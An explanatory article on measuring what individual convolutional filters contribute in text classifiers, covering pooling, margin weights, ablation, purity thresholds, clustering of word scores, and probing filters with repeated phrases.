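# Measuring what individual convolutional filters contribute in text classification networks

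## What a filter computes and three meanings of its contribution

A text classifier assigns a label to a piece of text, such as positive or negative for a film review, or one of twenty topics for a newsgroup post. A convolutional neural network does this with filters, which are small sets of learned weights. Each filter gives a score to every stretch of a fixed number of words or characters. The network keeps only a short summary of each filter's scores and computes the label from these summaries.

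Training sets all of these weights from labelled examples, so nobody decides in advance what a filter will respond to or whether it will be useful. People have to measure this afterwards, and they usually call it measuring the filter's "contribution". The word covers at least three quantities, whose values can differ even in a network with three filters. The arithmetic below shows why.

### From words to a margin

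*Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification* (Kim, 2014) set out the standard small version of the network, which has a single layer of filters. The network first turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for words with similar uses. Kim's vectors had 300 numbers each and were learned from 100 billion words of Google News. A filter three words wide therefore has 900 weights, one for each number in three neighbouring word vectors, plus a constant called the bias.

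An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. To score the n-gram that starts at position $i$, the network joins the vectors of its $\ell$ words into one long vector $\mathbf{u}_i$, multiplies this number by number with the weights $\mathbf{f}_j$ of filter $j$, sums the products and adds the bias $b_j$:

$$a_{ij} = \langle \mathbf{u}_i, \mathbf{f}_j \rangle + b_j$$

This score is the filter's activation at that position. Apart from the bias it is a sum over words, so it splits exactly into one part per word. Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, give the parts for a filter in a network that they trained on Amazon reviews of electronics. In "still working perfect" the three words add 1.58, 1.22 and 3.62, which makes 6.42. (They leave the bias out. It shifts all of a filter's activations by the same amount, so it can't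 change which n-gram scores highest.)

A text of $n$ words has $n-\ell+1$ n-grams of width $\ell$, and a longer text therefore produces a longer list of activations. The final layer needs a fixed number of inputs, which is the reason for pooling in *A Sensitivity Analysis of (and Practitioners' Guide to) Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015). Max pooling keeps only the highest activation in the list. A simple function, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, then replaces that number with zero if it is negative. The result is the pooled value:

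$$p_j = \max\left(0,\ \max_i a_{ij}\right)$$

Some networks, including the one in *SHAP values for Explaining CNN-based Text Classification Models* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2020), apply the ReLU before taking the maximum. The pooled value is the same in either order, because the ReLU never makes a lower activation exceed a higher one.

The last layer is linear. It scores each class $k$ by multiplying every pooled value by an output weight $W_{kj}$ and adding up:

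$$s_k = \sum_j W_{kj}\, p_j + \beta_k$$

With two classes, only the difference between the two scores affects the decision. This difference is the margin:

$$m = s_{+} - s_{-} = \sum_j v_j\, p_j + \beta, \qquad v_j = W_{+j} - W_{-j}$$

The number $v_j$ is the filter's margin weight, and $\beta$ is the difference between the two constants. The network predicts the positive label when the margin $m$ is above zero. It can also convert the margin into the probability of that label, $1/(1+e^{-m})$.

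Kim used 100 filters each of widths 3, 4 and 5, which gives 300 pooled values and, for a two-class task, 300 margin weights. Since no pooled value is below zero, the sign of a filter's margin weight determines whether the filter can raise or lower the margin. Jacovi and colleagues use the same fact to assign each filter to the class for which its output weight is largest.

Max-pooling always selects an n-gram for each filter, so even a filter whose weights favour the negative class selects one from a positive review. In a ten-filter network of Jacovi and colleagues, one such filter selected "looking and offers" from a review that praised how well a product fitted and protected. They call n-grams like this accidental. This n-gram was selected because no other scored higher, and reading it as a reason for the prediction would be a mistake.

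### Other ways of pooling, and deeper networks

Max pooling also ignores repetition. If a filter's activation is 6.0 at one position in a text and zero at the other 99, its maximum is 6.0. If ten positions reach 6.0, the maximum is the same. Mean pooling, which averages the activations over all positions, gives 0.06 in the first case and 0.6 in the second. The choice of pooling can therefore change which of two filters looks more active on the same text. *A Convolutional Neural Network for Modelling Sentences* (2014) describes a compromise called k-max pooling, which keeps the $k$ highest activations in their original order.

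Networks that take characters as input tend to be deeper than Kim's. *Deep Learning Based Text Classification* (Minaee, Kalchbrenner and colleagues, 2020) describes a comparison in which deep networks beat shallow ones on characters, while a shallow and wide network did better on words. In *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, Conneau, Schwenk and colleagues (2016) found that results improved with depth up to 29 convolutional layers, and they also tried 49. Every filter in their design is three positions wide, which in the first layer means three characters. A filter in the second layer scores three neighbouring positions of the first layer's output, across all 64 of that layer's filters. Filters in deeper layers therefore cover more characters, and four stacked layers span nine.

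The final layers of this network make a filter's contribution hard to measure. The last convolutional layer has 512 filters. The network keeps the eight highest activations of each and sends the resulting 4,096 numbers through three fully connected layers, with 2,048 units in each hidden layer, so no single weight $W_{kj}$ connects a filter to a class. A filter in an early layer is even further from the output, since its activations reach the classifier only through other filters.

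*Discovery of Natural Language Concepts in Individual Units of CNNs* (Na, Choe and colleagues, 2019) studies single filters in networks of this type and summarises each by its mean activation over all positions. The design of Conneau and colleagues instead passes each filter's top eight activations to the classifier, so a filter with a low mean may still contribute a few high values.

If a network has even one hidden layer between the pooled values and the output, a filter's contribution to a class can no longer be read directly from an output weight. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, used a hidden layer of 150 units and therefore could not include the method of Jacovi and colleagues in their comparison. Instead, they multiplied each pooled value by the gradient, the rate at which the class score changes with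 a small change in that value, and counted only positive gradients. Without a hidden layer, the gradient is $W_{kj}$ for every text. A hidden layer can make it vary between texts, so the same filter may raise a class's score in one review and lower it in another.

The best text classifiers no longer work in any of these ways. *Are We Really Making Much Progress in Text Classification?* (Scherp, Diera and colleagues, 2022), a survey that now covers methods up to May 2026, reports that fine-tuned transformers are generally strongest. A transformer is a network that relates the words of a text to one another directly, and these ones learn from large amounts of unlabelled text before they are trained on the task. On MR, a set of 10,662 short film reviews, the survey lists convolutional networks at 77.8 to 81.5% accuracy, and the transformers BERT-base and DeBERTa-base at 86.6% and 90.0%. On newsgroup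 posts, the convolutional figure is 82.2% and BERT-base gets 87.2%, while a logistic regression on weighted word counts, which ignores word order, gets 83.7%. The 81.5% on MR matches the figure that Kim obtained in 2014 by cross-validation rather than on a fixed test set, so the comparison is slightly inexact.

The one-layer network is also useful to study because the few formulas above describe its whole computation from word to margin, so a proposed measure of a filter's contribution can be compared with the exact arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues, who work on model risk at the bank Wells Fargo, add that regulated industries need explainable predictions and that a convolutional network can stand in for a model that is harder to analyze.

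### Three questions in one word

The example network below uses invented numbers. It has three filters, A, B and C, with margin weights +2.0, −1.5 and +0.2, and $\beta = 0$. For each of four reviews, the table gives each filter's pooled value, then that value multiplied by the filter's margin weight, which is what the filter adds to the margin.

| Review | Pooled A | Pooled B | Pooled C | A adds | B adds | C adds | Margin |
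|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive 1 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 6.0 | +6.00 | −0.75 | +1.20 | 6.45 |
| Positive 2 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | +4.00 | −1.50 | +1.00 | 3.50 |
| Negative 1 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 6.0 | +1.00 | −4.50 | +1.20 | −2.30 |
| Negative 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 5.0 | +1.00 | −3.75 | +1.00 | −1.75 |

The signs of the margins match the labels, so the network gets all four right.

A filter's contribution can mean **what text drives it**. The answer depends only on the computation up to the pooled value, so the margin weights don't matter. If C's weight changed from +0.2 to −20, the same n-grams would drive it just as strongly. C responds far more strongly than the other filters, with an average pooled value of 5.5 against 1.75 for B and 1.5 for A. We can't tell what C responds to because the table doesn't include the text, but a phrase that appears in both praise and complaints, perhaps "this product",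 would produce values like these.

A filter's contribution can also mean **how far it moves one prediction**. This is measured as a change in the margin, and it depends on both the filter and the review. Filter A adds 6.00 to the margin of the first positive review but only 1.00 to that of the first negative one. The average absolute change over the four reviews is 3.0 for A, about 2.6 for B and 1.1 for C.

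How much C contributes depends on the baseline, the pooled value that stands for no signal from the filter. The calculation above uses a baseline of zero, and by that measure C does better than expected, at least in places. In the first positive review, it adds 1.20, more than the 0.75 that B takes away. But C's pooled value is never near zero, so C adds 1.0 or 1.2 to every margin, whatever the label, and does almost nothing to separate good reviews from bad. Measured from its average of 5.5, C moves each margin by only 0.1 up or down, at most a tenth as much.

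Using the margin as the outcome, rather than the probability, also matters because it keeps the addition of contributions exact. Without C's share, the first positive review drops from a probability of 0.998 to 0.995, while the second negative review drops from 0.148 to 0.060. The margin shifts slightly more in the first case (1.20 against 1.00), but the probability shifts more than twenty times less, because the conversion from margin to probability flattens out when the margin is far from zero.

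The third meaning is **how much accuracy depends on the filter**, where accuracy is the share of texts in a whole set that the network labels correctly. Ablation gives a rough check. Its simplest form sets the filter's pooled value to zero for every text and counts the mistakes. Without A, the second positive review's score falls to −0.50, and the network mislabels only that review. Without B, both negative reviews are labeled positive, with scores of 2.20 and 2.00. Without C, no label changes.

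So C is the most active filter, A moves the margins furthest on average, and accuracy depends most on B. The last two measures disagree because accuracy changes only when a margin crosses zero. A supplies 6.00 of the 6.45 margin in the first positive review, but without A the margin is still 0.45 and the review keeps its label. Four reviews are far too few to rank filters in a real network, where these orderings may well agree more often. But because they can disagree, "the most important filter" is an incomplete description unless it specifies the measure.

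Trained networks show some evidence of the same gap. For each filter in a network trained on MR, Jacovi and colleagues looked for the lowest pooled value above which the network's prediction matched the filter's class at least 75% of the time. For filter 6, this threshold removed 99.99% of the activations. They then set every pooled value below its filter's threshold to zero, which effectively disabled filter 6, and accuracy rose slightly. The network could do without the pooled values that filter 6 had been supplying. The experiment doesn't isolate the filter's effect, since it discarded about 44% of all pooled values at once, but accuracy probably didn't depend much on filter 6.

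In the last layer of a network that sorts news stories into four topics, Na and colleagues counted how many filters responded to each word or phrase. They also replaced that word or phrase with meaningless characters and recorded the change in the loss, the error score that training is meant to reduce. The number of filters per phrase correlated at 0.49 with the effect on the loss, and at 0.73 with how common the phrase was in the training texts. Because these correlations are calculated across phrases, they don't show how much the network depends on any single filter. They do suggest that the number of filters that respond to a phrase depends partly on how common it is.

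Duplicate filters are another case in which the senses of contribution differ. Zhao and colleagues, citing earlier work, say that duplication is common in convolutional networks and grows with the number of filters in a layer; near-copies can select exactly the same n-gram from a text. Suppose filter A in the invented network were two identical filters with a margin weight of +1.0 each. All four margins would stay the same, and each copy would add 3.00 to the margin of the first positive review. But either copy could now be removed without changing any review's label, so someone who tested them one at a time would conclude that the network needed neither.

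## Finding what activates a filter in real text

The simplest way to find out what activates a filter is to run many texts through the trained network and read the n-grams with the highest activations. For each text and filter, the code records every activation, the pooled value, the position it came from, and the network's predicted label. Max pooling passes on only the value, so the position must be recorded separately to trace that value back to its words. Sorting the n-grams from all the texts by activation then gives a ranked list for each filter.

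*A Convolutional Neural Network for Modelling Sentences* (2014) gives an early example, using a network that labels film-review sentences. For each of the network's 288 first-layer filters, the paper ranks all seven-word n-grams in the validation and test sets by how strongly they activate the filter. It prints the top five for four of the filters. One list consists of praise, another consists of complaints, and the other two centre on the words "not" and "too" respectively.

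Ranking all n-grams by a filter's activation gives slightly different results from ranking only the pooled ones. In a network with plain max pooling, an n-gram that comes second in its own text never reaches the classifier, however high its activation, but it still appears in the full ranking. The pooled ranking leaves it out and has exactly one entry per text for each filter, so it better reflects what the classifier receives.

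Lists like these can teach people something about the data. In *Interpreting Neural Networks to Improve Politeness Comprehension*, Aubakirova and Bansal (2016) trained a network to separate polite from impolite requests by Wikipedia editors, then looked at the requests that activated each filter most. They found two patterns that an older classifier with handmade linguistic features lacked: strings of question marks ("helllo?????") and indefinite pronouns ("am i missing something here?"). When they added both to the older classifier and removed some weaker pronoun features, its accuracy rose from 82.6% to 83.8%. They estimate that the two new features account for about half of that gain. The convolutional network's accuracy was 85.8%. The patterns were therefore useful for the task, but this doesn't measure how much the network relied on the filters that responded to them.

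### Why the top of the list can mislead

Ranking n-grams by how strongly they activate a filter always puts something at the top, even when the filter is useless and all of its n-grams are accidental. A clearer example of an accidental n-gram comes from the electronics review containing "looking and offers", which was run through the ten-filter network of Jacovi and colleagues. The review is all praise, but six of the ten filters belong to the negative class. One positive filter and one negative filter selected the same n-gram, a full stop followed by "very well", with activations of 5.78 and 1.41 respectively. The n-gram isn't a complaint, and the negative filter selected it only because nothing else in the review activated that filter more strongly.

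Most accidental n-grams end up near the bottom of a long ranking, so someone who reads only the top ten will rarely see them and can't tell where the relevant n-grams stop and the accidental ones begin. That boundary could be 5,000th place for one filter and third for another, and both top-ten lists would look equally convincing.

A filter may respond strongly to one thing and more weakly to another. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) describes a unit in an image network whose highest activations come from snow and whose lower ones come from dogs. Anyone who looked only at the top images would call it a snow detector. Text filters can also have a second pattern that the top examples don't show, so it helps to have a rule for how far down the list of examples, ranked by activation, to read.

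### A threshold for each filter

Jacovi and colleagues proposed such a rule and tested it on three sets of reviews, each split evenly between positive and negative. Besides MR, they used Elec, with 200,000 training and 25,000 test reviews of electronics, and Yelp, with 560,000 training and 38,000 test reviews of businesses. Their networks had filters two, three and four words wide, and word vectors with only 50 dimensions.

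The rule starts from the class that each filter gets from its output weights. For every text, one notes the filter's pooled value and whether the network predicted the filter's class. The purity of a threshold $t$ is the share of agreement among the texts whose pooled value reaches it:

$$\text{purity}_j(t) = \frac{\text{number of texts } r \text{ with } p_j^{(r)} \ge t \text{ and } c^{(r)} = c_j}{\text{number of texts } r \text{ with } p_j^{(r)} \ge t}$$

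Here $p_j^{(r)}$ is the pooled value of filter $j$ on text $r$, $c^{(r)}$ is the label that the network predicts for that text, and $c_j$ is the filter's class. The filter's threshold is the lowest $t$ with a high enough purity, and a purity of 0.75 worked well in their experiments.

The invented three-filter network from the previous section illustrates this rule. Filter A belongs to the positive class and has pooled values of 3.0 and 2.0 on the positive reviews and 0.5 on both negative ones. At $t = 0.5$, all four reviews count and the purity is 0.5. At $t = 2.0$, only the positive reviews count and the purity is 1, so A's threshold is 2.0 (if we try only values that occur). Filter C has pooled values of 6.0 and 5.0 on the positive reviews and the same two values on the negative ones. Its purity is 0.5 at either value, and no threshold can reach 0.75. By this rule, C has no informative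 n-grams, even though it is the most active of the three filters.

The MR experiment in the previous section, where removing about 44% of the pooled values raised accuracy slightly, used a purity of 0.75. Results on Elec were similar. The share of values kept fell roughly linearly as the required purity rose. This is decent evidence that the network can do without many of the n-grams that max pooling selects. It's weaker evidence that purity is the right way to choose which ones to discard, because values below a threshold are low for their filter and would tend to affect the margin less anyway. A stricter test would discard the lowest 44% of each filter's values, without looking at the predictions, and compare the accuracy.

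The thresholds also differ between filters, so we can't judge from the raw activation alone whether an n-gram is informative. In a review complaining that a product "sucked", one negative filter selected "sucked was not" with an activation of 2.89, which passed its threshold. A positive filter selected "work overall a" with a higher activation of 3.59, but this didn't pass that filter's threshold.

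Filter 6 on MR lost 99.99% of its values. If that figure refers to pooled values, of which there is one per review, roughly one value remains from a set of about 10,000 reviews. The purity of a single review is either 0 or 1, so on balanced data a filter unrelated to the prediction still has about an even chance of getting a threshold, because its top-scoring review may happen to have the right label. A threshold supported by a handful of texts is therefore very weak evidence that the filter is related to the prediction, which is a good reason to report the share of surviving values next to the purity, as Jacovi and colleagues recommend.

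### Purity is a correlation

Purity compares a filter with the network's prediction, not with the true label. If the network mistakes sarcastic reviews for praise, those mistakes raise the purity of a positive filter that is active on the reviews. That's reasonable when the aim is to explain the network, but it means purity can't show that a filter indicates the correct label.

Purity can't show that the filter caused the prediction either. Suppose a filter responds to "highly recommend" and its margin weight is 0.01. Reviews with this phrase usually contain other praise, which is detected by other filters with large weights. The filter would have high purity but almost no effect on the margin. A filter may also correctly respond to praise for the screen in a review that otherwise complains about the battery, and lose purity because the other filters' contributions outweigh its own. Jacovi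 and colleagues expected this to get worse in larger networks, where each filter contributes less to the prediction. A fixed purity level would then discard more n-grams, and they advise choosing the level anew for each network and dataset.

Class balance matters just as much. On evenly split data, an irrelevant filter has a purity of about 0.5, and reaching 0.75 requires the odds of agreement to rise from 1 to 1 up to 3 to 1. In *Discovering influential text using convolutional neural networks*, Ayers, Sanford and colleagues (2024) trained a similar network to predict whether a company answered a consumer complaint on time. They didn't use purity, but their sample had 5,136 timely responses and 1,712 late ones, so exactly 75% were timely. If a network predicted "timely" at the same rate, every filter of the timely class would have a purity of 0.75 with its threshold at zero, and all of its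 n-grams would pass as informative. A filter of the other class would start at odds of 1 to 3 and would need a ninefold increase to pass. With twenty newsgroup topics of equal size, a filter would start at 1 to 19. Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg say in the notes to their released code that it has had little testing on more than two classes.

### Splitting an activation into word scores

Once the list contains only n-grams above the threshold, we can see which words produce the activation by splitting it into one score per word, as for "still working perfect" earlier. The table shows these scores for five n-grams and one filter that Jacovi and colleagues trained on Elec. The network treats the "'m" in "I'm" as a separate word.

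| N-gram | First word | Second word | Third word | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 'm really pleased | 2.59 | 1.86 | 5.05 | 9.50 |
| 'm not pleased | 2.59 | −3.40 | 5.05 | 4.24 |
| 'm really upset | 2.59 | 1.86 | −1.14 | 3.31 |
| am very satisfied | 2.01 | 2.17 | 5.09 | 9.26 |
| not very satisfied | −2.60 | 2.17 | 5.09 | 4.66 |

(The fourth row is off by 0.01 because of rounding.)

Replacing "really" with "not" lowers the activation by 5.26, from 9.50 to 4.24. The other two words' scores stay the same, because in this network a word's score depends only on the word and its position. "Not" scores −3.40 in the middle and −2.60 at the start because the weights differ between the two positions.

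This split helps when an n-gram contains two possible cues. In *FIND*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) trained networks to tell surgeons from nurses by their short biographies. Some filters selected n-grams such as "his surgical expertise" and "she supervises nursing students". Most of the crowd workers who saw these n-grams judged them relevant to the occupation. The researchers suspected that the filters also used gender, but a list of n-grams can't show whether they did. Word scores would help, because a high score for "his" means that the word itself raises the activation, regardless of the words around it.

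Fixed word scores require fixed word vectors. Ayers and colleagues used vectors from BERT, which change with the rest of the text. An activation still splits exactly into one part per word, but the score for "not" at a given position now varies from sentence to sentence. The vectors of a phrase also carry information from outside the phrase. A person who reads the whole text sees some context too, but Ayers and colleagues point out that there is no way to confirm that it is the same context.

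### Clustering the word scores

Jacovi and colleagues noticed that the top n-grams in real text almost never score high at every word position, although invented combinations of words could. In their Elec filter whose top n-gram is "still working perfect", for example, "isolation proves invaluable" gets 4.19 of its 5.61 activation from the last word. "Still holding strong" has nearly the same activation, 5.37, but spreads it over all three words as 1.58, 1.81 and 1.98. One possible explanation is that a filter detects several kinds of phrase, each with its own pattern of high and low scores.

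To test this, they took the n-grams above a filter's threshold, treated the word scores of each as a point (three numbers for a filter of width three), and grouped the points with Mean Shift, an algorithm that moves each point step by step towards the average of its neighbours until it settles where the points are densest. Points that settle in the same place form a cluster. The user chooses how far away a neighbour can be, and this largely determines the number of clusters, which isn't set in advance.

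For one filter of the positive class on Yelp, there were two clusters, with 83% and 17% of the n-grams.

| N-gram | First word | Second word | Third word | Sum | Cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| was super intriguing | 1.01 | 3.16 | 5.84 | 10.01 | larger |
| am so grateful | 2.59 | 3.27 | 4.07 | 9.93 | larger |
| go wrong bringing | 3.97 | 4.12 | 1.81 | 9.90 | smaller |
| also well worth | 1.83 | 3.06 | 4.22 | 9.11 | larger |
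| go wrong when | 3.97 | 4.12 | −0.40 | 7.69 | smaller |

In the larger cluster, the scores rise towards the last word, and the typical n-gram is a filler word, an intensifier and a positive word. In the smaller cluster, the first two words contribute nearly all of the total score. The two clusters have very similar totals, so the classifier can't distinguish the two kinds of phrase from the pooled value alone.

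In Yelp reviews, "go wrong" mostly appears in phrases like "can't go wrong", so it can activate a positive filter. When a three-word filter matches "go wrong when", the "can't" falls outside the n-gram, so it helps to print a few words on either side.

So this filter responds to two different kinds of phrase, but both affect the classifier in the same way. The filter has one output weight per class, so "go wrong bringing" moves the margin exactly as "am so grateful" would at the same activation. Jacovi and colleagues say that filters often detect several kinds of phrase, but they give no count, and they print clusters only for the Yelp filter. The clusters also group phrases by their pattern of scores, not their meaning. Phrases about unrelated things can share a cluster if their last word scores highest, and two phrases with the same meaning can fall into different clusters because the important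 word is in a different place. In the notes to the code, Jacovi and colleagues caution that clustering ["is not an exact science"](Jacovi and colleagues).

Work on language models also uses clusters, but groups texts by meaning. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) describes a method that samples texts that strongly activate a unit, represents each text's content as a vector, sorts the vectors into a preset number of groups, and writes one description per group. *NeuronScope* (2026) reports well-separated clusters for a single unit of a Llama model, including one of irregular strings of letters. Grouping by meaning would probably also work for convolutional filters, and would separate unrelated phrases that happen to share a score pattern. The advantage of word scores is that they are computed directly by the filter.

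A classifier is harder to repair when a single filter responds to several patterns. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues let people switch off filters that looked irrelevant or harmful, but they note that this is difficult when a filter has one useful pattern and one harmful one, because switching it off affects both.

### Negative n-grams

The other explanation for low word scores is that a position in the filter serves to rule words out. In the larger Yelp cluster, the first position usually holds a filler word with a modest score. That position may serve to give "not" a very low score, so that a negated phrase falls below the threshold. N-grams with "not" or "n't" in that position do fail to pass.

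Jacovi and colleagues searched for such cases by taking the top n-grams of each cluster and looking below the threshold for n-grams that differ from them in only one word. They kept those with the lowest activations and called them negative n-grams. "'m not pleased" and "'m really upset" are both negative n-grams of "'m really pleased", but their activations are low for different reasons. "'m not pleased" keeps "pleased", the word that supplied most of the original activation, and its scores would add up to 7.64 without the −3.40 for "not". "'m really upset" loses "pleased", and its other two words add up to only 4.45 even without the −1.14 for "upset".

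A word counts as ruling a phrase out if the n-gram fails the filter's threshold but would pass with the negative scores left out. The exact threshold isn't published, but it must be above 4.66, because "not very satisfied" failed with that activation. So "'m really upset" doesn't meet the test, and "'m not pleased" does if the threshold is no higher than 7.64.

"Is not useful", "is not good" and "am not satisfied" all drop below the threshold as well, but "not" scores −3.40 in each, so they count as a single piece of evidence for a veto on "not". Other words in the same position give better support: "only" scores −2.82, "no" −1.88 and "probably" −1.66. These words all weaken or reverse praise, and their scores are unlikely to all be negative by chance. Comparing them with the scores of ordinary words in that position would strengthen the case.

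A veto gives a filter a different kind of second function than a second cluster does. The filter still detects praise, but it responds less strongly when another word cancels the praise. The veto is incomplete, since an activation of 4.24 is still positive. If "'m not pleased" is the highest-scoring n-gram in a review, an ordinary network without thresholds passes the 4.24 on, and it counts *in favour* of the positive class, only less than 9.50 would. Any evidence for the negative class has to come from other filters.

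### Choosing the corpus, the threshold and the number of examples

Searching the training texts for the n-grams that most activate a filter shows what it could have learned, including accidents of the data. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues did this for a network that separates newsgroup posts on Christianity from posts on atheism, and found that many of the prominent words for atheism were people's names, such as Keith and Schneider. These names would hardly occur in a collection of web pages about religion, so the same filters would have different top n-grams there. The interpretation of a filter therefore depends on the corpus used.

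Texts that the network hasn't seen are a better check on whether a pattern is general. Ayers and colleagues trained a network on one part of a set of 28,386 Chinese social media posts to predict which posts a censorship tool would flag, then took the filters' top phrases from another part. The tool also returned the blacklisted phrase, so they could check the filters' phrases against it. The filters recovered at least five of the most common censored phrases. The top three phrases for the strongest filter all named the Wuhan Institute of Virology, while the blacklisted phrase was "Wuhan virus". The institute's Chinese name begins with the characters for "Wuhan virus", so the filter had matched the right text, but someone who saw only the translated phrases might have concluded that the institute's name was blacklisted.

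Their complaint data had no answer key, and the labels fit less closely. They labeled one filter "credit disputes" based on phrases such as "they were entered as if" and "items are blended into my". When a label fits the top phrases only loosely, the filter may respond to several patterns, or the label may be wrong. A corpus can also be too uniform to show what a filter detects. They dropped filters whose activations varied by less than 0.05 across the texts, on a scale from 0 to 1, because such filters hardly distinguish one text from another.

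If the threshold is too low, the lists fill up with punctuation and sentence fragments, and the same n-gram appears under filters of opposite classes. If it's too high, a filter keeps only a few near-identical phrases, which leaves nothing to cluster. Two quick checks can test the choice of threshold. The n-grams just above it should look different from those just below it, and running the network without the values below it shouldn't reduce accuracy much.

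A short list of examples can easily miss a second pattern. If we draw n-grams at random from those above the Yelp filter's threshold, five draws miss the smaller cluster 39% of the time and ten miss it 16% of the time. Getting this below 5% takes 17 draws. Taking the top n-grams instead can make this worse if the second pattern has lower activations. Repeated phrases also take up space, so the list should include each phrase only once.

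Research on language models has moved away from relying only on the texts that activate a feature most strongly. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that descriptions written from these top examples are more specific but miss more of the weaker examples. The first few can also be unusual, so *FADE* (2025) samples from the top 1,000 texts instead. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to ten top examples plus five from each quarter of the nonzero activations, and tests the descriptions on separate articles.

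The recent system most similar to a convolutional text classifier is probably the detector of AI-written text that Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) present in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*. Its units are features that a second network, a sparse autoencoder, extracts from a language model. As in Kim's design, the detector takes each unit's maximum over the text and feeds it to a linear layer. To describe a unit, Dugan and colleagues sort the documents into bands by this maximum, add a band of documents where the unit is inactive, and have a language model write a description from ten documents across the bands. The model then predicts the band of each of 50 documents from the description alone. A description that fits only the top examples does badly on this test, which would be easy to apply to filters.

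Even with a sensible number of examples, a different sample may look different. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored descriptions of sparse autoencoder features while changing one choice at a time. On the smaller of their two language models, the random draw of examples accounted for 59% of the variance in one common score, while the type of autoencoder accounted for less than 7%. Filters in a small network may well be more stable, but the risk is similar because the code by Jacovi and colleagues also has a setting that reads only a random sample of the texts to save time. Running the code twice with different samples is an easy way to check whether the results are stable. If a cluster appears in only one of the two runs, the sample was too small to establish whether the filter has that second pattern.

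## Probing a filter with constructed text

A larger sample makes a filter's list of top n-grams more stable, but it can't separate the effects of words that usually occur together. Suppose a filter deep in a network for restaurant reviews is most active on complaints about "rude staff". If reviewers seldom write "rude" without "staff", thousands of reviews may not show whether the filter responds to "rude", to "staff" or only to the two together. Three artificial texts would answer this much faster: one with only "rude", one with only "staff" and one with both.

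Constructed text is most useful for probing filters in deeper layers. In a one-layer network with fixed word vectors, the word scores from the previous section already give each word's share of a filter's activation. A deeper filter's activation can't be divided this way because earlier layers apply nonlinear functions like the ReLU.

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, give two more reasons to construct text instead of searching a corpus. They study neurons, each of which is a single number in a layer's output and roughly comparable to a filter in a convolutional network. First, a corpus of well-formed sentences yields grammatical top n-grams even for a neuron that doesn't respond to grammar. Second, if a neuron responds to both food and sport, which seldom appear in the same sentence, the corpus may reveal only one of the two. Cardoso,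 Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, add that a text's topic can similarly be correlated with its language, and that the corpus people search is typically smaller than the model's training corpus.

### Repeating one phrase

Na and colleagues tested phrases using replicated text, which consists of one word or phrase repeated over and over. Their first network was a smaller version of the deep character-level classifier by Conneau and colleagues, with four blocks of 64, 128, 256 and 512 filters. They trained it separately to classify AG News articles by topic, Yelp reviews as positive or negative, and DBpedia entries by category, such as company, athlete or village. Their second was ByteNet, a convolutional translation network, which they trained to translate English into German, French and Czech. They studied its encoder, which reads the English sentence and has 15 layers of 1,024 filters.

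For each filter, they ran all the training sentences through the trained network and kept the ten with the highest mean activation. A parser then broke these sentences into grammatical units. From "John hit the balls" it produces the four single words, "the balls", "hit the balls" and the whole sentence, and a second program splits "balls" into "ball" and "s". All of these pieces become candidates. Na and colleagues repeated each candidate ("the ball the ball the ball") until the text reached the average length of a training sentence, and measured the filter's mean activation on it. This is the degree of alignment between filter $j$ and candidate $c$:

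$$\text{DoA}_{j}(c) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} a_{ij}(r_c)$$

Here $r_c$ is the replicated text and $L$ is the number of positions in it. The three candidates with the highest values become the filter's description. All the replicated texts have the same length because single copies would favour long phrases. Na and colleagues rejected the other measures they tried because of the same bias.

Some of the results are easy to interpret. One filter in the first layer of a classifier was matched with the years 1999, 1969 and 1992, and one in the second layer with "soft", "software" and "wi". In the last encoder layer of ByteNet, one filter was matched with "what", "who" and "where", and another with "sure", "know" and "aware". The ByteNet results are more interesting because the network takes characters as input and the words in each group have few letters in common.

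Phrases made up a smaller share of the descriptions in the first layer than in later ones, as expected for filters that cover only a few characters. In the translation networks, the mix of morphemes, words and phrases settled by about the fifth layer. Na and colleagues then retrained ByteNet with different numbers of encoder layers. Translation quality hardly changed above six layers and fell sharply below four. The deeper layers may therefore have added little, although there are other possible explanations.

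Every candidate comes from ten real sentences, so if a filter's second pattern doesn't occur in those ten, the replicated text can't reveal it. The parser further limits candidates to morphemes, words and phrases. One translation filter had top sentences full of commas, but its description left them out because a comma is none of these. A filter in the fourth layer of a classifier was assigned phrases such as "very disappointing" and "absolute worst place", each of which appeared only once in its top sentences. Na and colleagues think this filter responds to the tone of a text, which the phrases capture indirectly.

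### What repetition adds to the phrase

Repeating "the ball" also creates "ball the". Each new copy adds nine characters (eight for the phrase and one for the space), so a filter that spans nine characters is applied to nine different strings. Two of them contain the whole phrase "the ball", and the other seven join the end of one copy to the start of the next.

The effect of repeating a phrase depends on the pooling, because repetition raises the mean activation but not the maximum. For example, an invented filter two words wide might give 6.0 to "the ball", −1.0 to "ball the" and zero to everything else. In a 20-word text, ten copies of "the ball" in a row give a mean activation of 2.68, compared with 0.32 for a single copy, and the maximum is 6.0 in both cases.

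Under max pooling, replicating a phrase can even be misleading. If the two scores were swapped, so that "ball the" got 6.0 and "the ball" got −1.0, the replicated text of "the ball" would still have a maximum of 6.0, but it would come entirely from the joins between copies. For a network of Kim's type, it's safer to test each phrase once, with neutral words or padding around it.

The swap lowers the mean only from 2.68 to 2.32, and in a longer text the difference almost vanishes. This happens in any one-layer network that averages its activations without a ReLU, because in a long replicated text each word of the phrase meets each position of the filter equally often. The mean activation is then the average of what the words would score if each were repeated alone, so word order has no effect and no phrase can score higher than its best word. Phrases can do so in the networks of Na and colleagues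 because those networks have nonlinear functions between their layers. Repeating the phrase with its words reversed would show how much of the score depends on their order.

Repeating a single word also adds together its scores at different positions. In the Elec filter from the previous section that responds to "'m really pleased", the word "not" scores −2.60 in the first position, −3.40 in the second and −2.49 in the third. Replicated text would give it −8.49, which is the score for "not not not", a phrase that doesn't appear in real reviews.

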